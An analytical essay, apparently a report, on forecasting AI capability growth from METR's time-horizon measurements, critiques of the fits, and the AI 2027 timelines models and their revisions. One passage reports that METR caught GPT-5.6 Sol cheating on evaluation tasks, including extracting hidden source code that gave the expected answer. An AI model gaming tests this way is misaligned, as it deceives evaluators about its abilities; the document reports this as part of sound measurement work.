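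Kwa and colleagues forecast when the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to beat most experts at month-long tasks would outperform people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Their other reason was that new employees start to be useful after about a month. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.0. The dates below count from 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview.

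| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 131 days | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 196 days | March 2028 | February 2030 |

The choice of window shifts the forecast dates by a year for the first milestone and two years for the second. No statistical test can settle which window to use, because a forecaster who picks the 89-day doubling time assumes that whatever changed in 2024 will last.

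In a single check covering one year, the paper's 143-day doubling time, estimated from 2024 models, fit METR's measurements better than a 207-day doubling time. Starting from o3's original horizon of 110 minutes, the 207-day rate would have given 6.7 hours by 8 May 2026, and the 143-day rate would have given 12 hours. By then, METR's measurements had reached the 16-hour limit of its tasks.

### How late a fitted line registers a break

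The change in 2024 also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an old rate of about 8 points a year. A forecaster who extended the old rate from April 2024 to the end of 2025 would have expected a rise of 13 points, while the new rate gives 25.

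In November 2026 Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cited a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule the missing 12 points equal 2.4 doublings, so the forecaster's horizon would have been too short by a factor of about five. The same rule converts the two rates to doubling times of 7.6 and 4 months, close to METR's own figures. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

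Refitting the line each month would have helped little. When measurements are evenly spaced, the slope of a least-squares line is a weighted average of the slopes between successive measurements, with the most weight on the middle of the record and the least on the ends. If the growth rate changes after five steady years, the refitted line has moved only 7% of the way to the new slope after one year, 20% after two and 50% after five. METR's line adjusts faster because its models are concentrated towards the recent end, but the doubling time estimated from data since 2019 is still more than twice the one estimated from data since 2024.

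A short window solves this problem but contains few data points. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they had low confidence in the faster trend.

Knowing what caused the break would help more than a few extra data points. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so the fields suit reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models. Epoch found no such speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If reinforcement learning explains the break, the 89-day rate may apply only to work with checkable answers. Progress could also slow once developers can no longer greatly increase the share of computation they spend on reinforcement learning.

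### Few long tasks and too much room for choice

The newest points have the most influence on a trend fitted to a short window, and they are also the least certain. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) calculated in March that a fifth of such estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

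The March post also explained that METR's software had mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This moved the 50% point towards longer tasks for strong models, and removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other defensible choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different shape of success curve | up to 35% lower for recent models |
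| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | 25–40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, very uncertain |

Excluding public tasks lowers the estimate almost entirely because it removes a handful of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these problems. Combining these choices gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon as low as five hours and nine minutes, instead of twelve hours. That difference of 1.2 doublings would delay every date in the table above by three and a half to eight months.

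These corrections lower the estimates for recent models more than those for old ones, so they also flatten the trend. At 89 days per doubling, two years contain 8.2 doublings. Removing 1.2 doublings lengthens the doubling time to about 105 days, which is much closer to the fast estimate than to the slow one. METR thought the choice of tasks mattered more than these corrections. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings, which is slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026), who quotes Rein in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

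In June the method stopped giving a usable answer, because the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if those attempts are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

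Under the last rule, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the one-month threshold in June 2026, but under the first, its horizon was shorter than Opus 4.6's had been four months earlier. METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is sensible when judging a model's risks, but a measurement interpreted using the trend cannot also be used to test it.

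### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. It added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

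A 40-hour week is only 1.3 doublings above 16 hours, which is well within the error of either measurement, so the new level is weak evidence about the rate of growth. The reported doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. If the time horizon keeps doubling at that rate from 40 hours in November, it will reach a working month around July 2027 and a working year in August 2028.

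### Statistical objections and METR's answers

*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the fitted curve for putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. The model had failed every task between two and four hours long, and those failures pulled the logistic curve down at shorter lengths. The critique also notes that the important range of task lengths contained only 14 samples.

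METR compared alternative curves for estimating the horizons. For Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, reasonable curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A version with one slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A 1.5-fold error matters little over the series since 2019, which covered almost twelve doublings by the time of o3. It matters more for the short window, where a few models determine the trend's slope.

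Another criticism, made by Nathan Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But if they were all twice as fast as typical programmers, every horizon would change by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. A bias changes the doubling time only if it grows with the length of the task. Suppose METR timed the 30-second tasks correctly, but its eight-hour tasks really take four hours, with the error growing steadily in between. The range would then contain 8.9 doublings instead of 9.9, and the doubling time since 2019 would rise from 196 days to about 218. This change is modest, but METR timed too few long tasks to rule out a larger one.

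The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% standard because a tool that fails half the time is unreliable. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, so a working month was 5.4 doublings away at that standard, instead of 3.4 at 50%. The two extra doublings add six months at the fast rate and 13 at the slow one. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but says it can't measure a 99% horizon without many more tasks, most of them very short.

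Even the 80% figure depends on the statistical model. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, built a Bayesian version and agreed with an outside critic that the calculation has to average over any variation in how hard tasks of the same length are for an AI system. METR's original model leaves out this variation.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a claim about exponential progress needs a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as a degree is for temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has one. Going from a time horizon of one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from ten hours to twenty. This undermines statements such as "AI is improving exponentially", but a dated forecast needs only a threshold on the same scale as the data and some reason to think the curve will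 keep its shape until it reaches that threshold.

METR chose an exponential because it fits the record much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-curve because it had seen no slowdown, and because an S-curve fitted only to early data can have its ceiling almost anywhere. The DNA forecaster in the opening example had the same problem. In January, one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), agreed that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

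### Benchmark hours and research hours

A horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks may not mean that AI can do a month of real research, which is the result that would matter most. METR designed the tasks to be self-contained, so that a person with no knowledge of the project could do them. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors without such knowledge took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its usual maintainers did, and that AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. A task that takes a contractor a month (167 hours) could therefore take a maintainer as little as nine hours.

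METR also rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. If that holds generally, AI's time horizon on real work trails its benchmark horizon by a fixed number of doublings, which a forecaster can convert into a delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers some support. It reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, in science questions, mathematics contests and software, but these fields also have checkable answers. The same year, METR noted that AI agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill work such as remote executive assistance.

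Naam used records from inside AI companies to measure the lag directly. He estimated an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on tasks that OpenAI staff gave to AI models, after adjusting for impossible requests and faulty tools. At Google it was about nine minutes. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at the 89-day rate or 32 months at the 196-day rate.

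Part of that gap arises because the two figures measure different people's time. If experts inside a company work 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors, a factor of roughly two to seven remains unexplained. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks would suggest. If so, adding a fixed delay to a date forecast on one measure won't give the date for the other. The data cover only five months at one company, whose staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, so they don't establish that the gap is growing. But they are more direct evidence about the automation of AI research than another point on METR's trend line would be.

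METR has also tested AI agents on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and AI agents spend for the same improvement. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models started from the March 2026 record with up to $10,000 each. The budget at which a person becomes better value than the AI ranged from nothing to $3,300, enough for about 22 hours of human work. The two best models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

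The November update included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can't estimate a delay from the first result, because a success rate that has always been zero provides no trend to extrapolate.

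### Erdil on tasks that AI cannot yet do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI article, Ege Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but thinks it misleads on tasks that AI can't do at all. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do work for which a programmer could write out the rules, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out question answering, programming and mathematics, all of which were central to AI by 2025. Erdil expects as many surprises in the next decade, so he thinks forecasters who look only at present abilities will predict that the large economic effects will arrive later than they do.

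His alternative starts from the brain. He thinks people already have enough computing power to match the brain's processing and a lifetime of learning, and enough data for most tasks, but lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10^45 operations. If researchers have used up to 10^30 so far, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between the two, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of them and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true chance should be significantly higher, since a worse algorithm with more computing power might be enough.

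Like the other forecasts based on the brain, this one depends on a limit nobody has measured. If 10^36 operations were certain to be enough, the 20% would become 50%.

Extrapolation also has a better record than Erdil's examples suggest. Frey and Osborne judged which kinds of work computers would be able to do rather than extending a measured curve. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Erdil criticises for estimating that AI would raise output by only 0.7% in ten years, did not extend one either. Fitted curves predicted the costs of energy technologies more accurately than experts did. Naam thinks the charts are wrong about real work, but he calls their makers "stunningly accurate" in many of their predictions.

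METR's scale also partly addresses Erdil's warning. GPT-2 could not do an hour-long software task at all in 2019, but the scale still shows how far the task was beyond it, because it measures tasks by how long they take humans. Later models closed that gap at a fairly steady rate. This approach works for longer versions of tasks that AI already does. Designing a useful evaluation or choosing a research direction may be different kinds of task, and Erdil's warning still applies to them.

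### Explaining the trend by its inputs

Kwa and colleagues wrote that training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would probably speed up the trend. They also wrote that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down, though better algorithms would offset part of the slowdown.

A simple causal model shows how much a slowdown in computing could affect the time horizon. It assumes that the horizon's doublings are proportional to the doublings of effective compute. At Epoch's growth rates, effective compute doubles 3.4 times a year, with 1.8 of those doublings coming from physical computation and 1.6 from algorithms. The horizon doubles 1.9 times a year at the 196-day rate, so each doubling of effective compute brings a little over half a doubling of the horizon. In the slowdown scenario, physical computation doubles half as often from May 2026.

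| Assumption | Doubling time of the horizon | Wait from 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Computation grows as before | 196 days | 22 months |
| Computation slows, algorithms don't | 268 days | 30 months |
| Both slow in the same proportion | 392 days | 44 months |

The last row would apply if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms. But nobody has shown that the horizon is proportional to effective compute, and the break in 2024 suggests that the kind of training matters as well as the amount.

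Researchers disagree about which inputs explain the latest progress. In November METR reported on 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

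The forecast dates depend on which explanation of the speed-up is right. If it came from faster growth in companies' spending, it will end when they can't keep raising that spending. If it comes from AI doing research, it could strengthen as the models improve, and then even the 89-day line would be too slow. Outsiders can't check METR's attribution because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

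The horizons of public models don't yet show that the pace has doubled. They double every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is no faster than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024. But METR's study of Anthropic included unreleased models, and a fitted line would take a year or more to show much of the change.

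## The AI 2027 timelines model and its successors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The story is too detailed for anyone to expect all of it to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the story, recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to one important detail, the goals its AIs adopt.

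A separate statistical model supports the date. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended METR's time-horizon trend and added a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. It forecasts when the leading company will have a superhuman coder internally. Each copy of this system would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and with 5% of its computing power the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. The system has to carry out experiments but doesn't have to choose them. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no slowdown, whether government-imposed or voluntary.

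### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The simpler of the model's two methods, time-horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the only input taken directly from data. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and calculated when the trend would reach it. They then added a few months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they sell.

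| Input | Lifland's central value (80% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | 15 minutes (no interval) | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, between METR's trends of 7 and 3.5 months |
| Horizon needed | 10 working years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgement |
| Shape of growth | 45% constant doubling time, 45% shrinking, 10% lengthening | Judgement |
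| Change per doubling, if not constant | 10% (no interval) | Judgement |
| Making the coder fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research by a superhuman coder | 8.5-fold (2.5 to 40) | Judgement |

Lifland thought the coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks because they are easier than real work in several ways. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, which is 80 times shorter than Lifland's ten years.

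The model first calculates how many months of progress the milestone needs at the 2024 pace, then uses the feedback loop to adjust how quickly that progress happens. Half of the progress comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, and half from better algorithms, which it does. Algorithmic research starts at 1.1 times its 2024 pace and reaches 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. The overall pace is then the average of 8.5 and 1, or 4.75 times that of 2024.

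Lifland and Jurkovic's other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The top AI score was about 0.6 at the time, and the forecasters estimated when it would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They then listed the abilities that such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland estimated 18 months for longer tasks and a total of 24.5 months for the other six gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch estimated a total of about 62 months for the same six gaps.

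One critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people are bad at listing the abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps after AI closes the old ones. Someone replied in the same discussion that earlier benchmarks were further from real work, and that people could see this when they made them. Lifland included 5.5 months for gaps he hadn't thought of, but nobody has a record to base that number on.

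| Median date for a superhuman coder (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After allowing for everything else | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

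In the AI 2027 story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of the final medians. The authors had chosen the single most likely year, which comes before the median in a distribution with a long tail of late dates.

### Doublings that get shorter

Lifland gave 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If one doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. In general, if the first takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

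t × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d).

With d at 0.9, this total stays below ten times the first doubling time, however large n is. An infinite time horizon is therefore 40 months away if the first doubling takes four months, and 45 months away if it takes 4.5 months, as in the model. The table gives the wait from a 15-minute horizon, not counting any speed-up from AI research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time than the last |
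|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 working year | 13.0 | 58 months | 34 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 working years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

How capable a superhuman coder must be matters much less to the forecast date if the doubling time shrinks. Lifland and Jurkovic disagree about this threshold by a factor of 80, which shifts the date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant but by less than eight if it shrinks. A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold can therefore still get a fairly precise date.

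That precision depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each takes 5% less, a ten-year horizon is 51 months away instead of 37. If each takes 20% less, it is 22 months away. The forecast now depends on an uncertain rate of acceleration instead of an uncertain threshold, and the forecaster needs separate evidence for that rate.

METR's measurements can hardly show whether each doubling takes less time than the last. A 10% cut in a doubling time of 4.5 months is about two weeks, while the uncertainty interval for a single model's time horizon can span several doublings. The faster growth since 2024 doesn't settle the question either, because a single jump to a faster constant rate would look much the same for several years. Under a constant rate, the horizon threshold matters as much as ever.

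### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and found errors and choices that seemed unjustified. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding the errors and responded at the end of the year in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

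titotal's main objection was to the choice of curve, since countless curves grow faster than exponentially. titotal fitted two of them to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also showed that one of the authors' arguments for acceleration was backwards. If companies now release models sooner after finishing them, the public trend looks steeper than the true one.

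The authors withdrew that argument and admitted that their thinking had been underdeveloped. They still disputed the conclusion, and decided they should have given accelerating growth a probability of more than 45%. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, as METR points out in its paper. The horizon can become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute only if it grows faster than exponentially at some point. They also argued that long tasks mostly require planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do this for a year-long project needs to learn little more for a two-year one.

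These are good reasons to expect acceleration eventually, but neither shows when it will start. Growth could stay nearly exponential until horizons reach months or years, and Lifland's intuitions lean that way. When he compared the step from one hour to four with the step from one week to four, his answers implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before. His answers comparing the step from one week to four with the step from one year to four implied 30%. He called this weak evidence. If it is right, the model's curve accelerates too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

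titotal's next point was that the date barely depends on where the trend starts. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035. For dates after the curve reaches infinity, the formula returns meaningless complex numbers. The authors answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how hard a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. The answer is consistent, but it shows again that the forecast depends on knowing how doubling times change with the horizon.

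titotal also criticised the two inputs without intervals, the starting horizon and the 10%. The authors thought uncertainty about the starting horizon would have little effect, and this is probably right, since a twofold error shifts the date by at most one doubling. Leaving out the uncertainty in the 10% is harder to defend. Lifland had added it in a revision dated May 2025, though it moved his median by only about a month.

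The most consequential error emerged when titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the speed-up between its starting value of 1.1 and its final value of 8.5. Halfway to the milestone, the code made algorithmic research 3.06 times as fast as in 2024. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87.

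A milestone that needs 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, roughly the model's median, arrives after 31 months with the bug and 39 without it. In the authors' full simulation, fixing the bug moved the median nine months later and improved the match with past progress. Going back six years from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the curve with shrinking doubling times gives about nine doublings, and METR measured about 11. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months would give 16. The authors admitted that the good match was partly luck, since they hadn't tested it before publishing.

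They conceded two more mistakes. They had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen. The authors now agree that the RE-Bench step had basically no purpose, though they deny misrepresenting it. A graph they had circulated as the path of AI progress in *AI 2027* also didn't come from the model, and its code contained a separate bug. Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited new AI models that fell on the graph's curve as modest support for their forecast. The authors replied that the actual model predicted lower horizons for 2025, so the same results would have supported the forecast more strongly.

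Lifland's May revision had already moved his median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, 13 months, came from Davidson's assumption that each gain in software takes more research than the last. With the bug fixed as well, the median was November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. These corrections moved the median by more than two years without any new information about AI.

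Some of the dispute was about whether such models are worth publishing. titotal thinks people should make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and worries that a shaky model with impressive graphs will persuade them to do otherwise. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid making assumptions about when AI will arrive, since a student who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school is in effect assuming that it will arrive late. He is right that decisions depend on such assumptions, but that is a reason to use a rough model cautiously. Readers of the original model had little warning of how much of it came from intuition until the authors added a disclaimer saying so in December 2025.

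titotal ended with six curves that could each claim to fit the data. They put Jurkovic's threshold anywhere from mid-2026 to never, and two of the six have since failed. One used the model's own accelerating growth with Jurkovic's median inputs, and it required an 80% horizon of about 250 hours by mid-2026. Naam's estimate for Mythos Preview was four hours, six doublings short.

### A rebuilt model with a different milestone

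In December 2025 the project released the AI Futures Model, which merges the two methods. It relates the time horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time, accounts for diminishing returns to research, and treats choosing experiments as a separate skill from coding. Its simulations begin in 2012, so anyone can compare them with what happened. The model no longer uses RE-Bench, but it still includes accelerating growth in the time horizon, with a median estimate that each doubling is now 8% easier than the last.

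The milestone also changed from a superhuman coder to an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one. Unlike the definition of a superhuman coder, this one doesn't require copies that work 30 times as fast as the best engineer, so dates for the two milestones aren't directly comparable.

The new model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises its sensitivity to just one of them, the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next. Varying that parameter could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes it easier to understand, but it may leave out something important. The 21-year range is more informative than either model's central date, because the main evidence for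 how difficulty changes is still the two arguments that the AI 2027 team gave titotal.

### Why the medians moved

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Journalists reported the later dates as a retreat from *AI 2027*. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that these articles contained substantial errors. The scenario's year had never been anyone's median forecast, but the medians had moved later.

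One reason was that the authors had raised their estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes in August 2025, 0.8 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. The authors calculated a doubling time of about seven months counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, and four months counting from their own publication on 1 April. The four-month figure seems to be a mistake, because dividing the 4.2 months between 1 April and 7 August by 0.8 gives 5.3 months. Either way, the choice of starting date changes the estimate a lot when the data cover less than one doubling.

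By April 2026, however, the evidence favored shorter timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's new task set and the high scores of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

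Cutting a threshold to a third has the smaller effect, because it removes only 1.6 doublings. The table starts from an illustrative 80% horizon of one hour and leaves out the feedback from AI research.

| Assumptions | Wait with a constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling takes 8% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months per doubling, 3-year threshold | 69 months | 45 months |
| 4 months per doubling, 3-year threshold | 50 months | 32 months |
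| 4 months per doubling, 1-year threshold | 44 months | 30 months |

On the accelerating curve, the faster doubling time makes the date a year earlier, while the lower threshold makes it only two or three months earlier. Together, the two changes account for most of the year-and-a-half shift in Kokotajlo's median.

Kokotajlo also used Opus 4.6 to decide how long a horizon is enough, after METR's measurement of the same model's horizon had raised the trend. This is legitimate if the model was more useful than its horizon suggested, but it counts the same evidence twice if he was impressed by the abilities that METR had already measured.

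A commenter on a forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that with a constant doubling time of 125 days, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029. At that rate, it would reach Kokotajlo's one-year threshold around May 2030, almost two years after his median. His present doubling time of four months is practically the same, so the difference comes mainly from his expectation that progress will accelerate.

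In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up researchers. Its forecast dates became slightly earlier, and the authors felt more confident in them. A larger change followed on 10 November in its next update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

That update came as many forecasters were reacting to METR's report on AI-assisted research inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, who had defended smooth progress against Yudkowsky in 2021, now also expects very rapid progress very soon. Zvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and says he differs from the project on this.

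He also thinks many people should have changed their views earlier, because the report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves. That is a reasonable criticism of people who already believed the companies, but the outside investigation was new evidence for anyone who suspected them of exaggerating, even with Anthropic's redactions.

### Events compared with the scenario

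In February 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* allows 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. The project used similar arithmetic in April to support a date of 2028 for the automated coder.

A discussion on Second Thoughts breaks that average into its parts. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, but the speed-up of AI research was at 17%. Benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. One participant replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

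An average pace is a poor guide because the predictions are progressing at such different rates and don't matter equally to the date. Data centres and benchmark scores can stay on schedule without AI speeding up research, but the scenario reaches superintelligence in 2027 only if AI speeds it up greatly. When titotal removed that speed-up from Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps forecast, the median moved four years later. In early 2026, the predicted speed-up was the furthest behind schedule of the scenario's predictions, and it mattered most to the later dates.

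The measured horizons, by contrast, grew faster than the model projected. Without any speed-up from AI research, a horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025 would grow to just under two hours by May 2026 if it doubled every 4.5 months, and to nearly two and a half hours if each doubling took less time than the last. Naam's figure of four hours for Mythos Preview exceeds both, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

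### How much AI speeds up AI research

The authors estimated that AI was making algorithmic research about 9% faster when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. They combined the guesses of six people, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, and acknowledged that there was no direct measurement to compare the result with.

The amount of code people write with AI is easier to observe, but faster coding is only part of faster research. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster, because computing power still limits experiments. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress would be about 7.5% faster.

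Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, using language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. The increase suggests that AI was helping more, but it doesn't show how much AI sped up the arrival of better models.

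Company leaders have made broader claims. The Random Archivist, in *2027*, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Such statements confirm that the loop exists but don't show how strong it is, which a forecaster needs to know.

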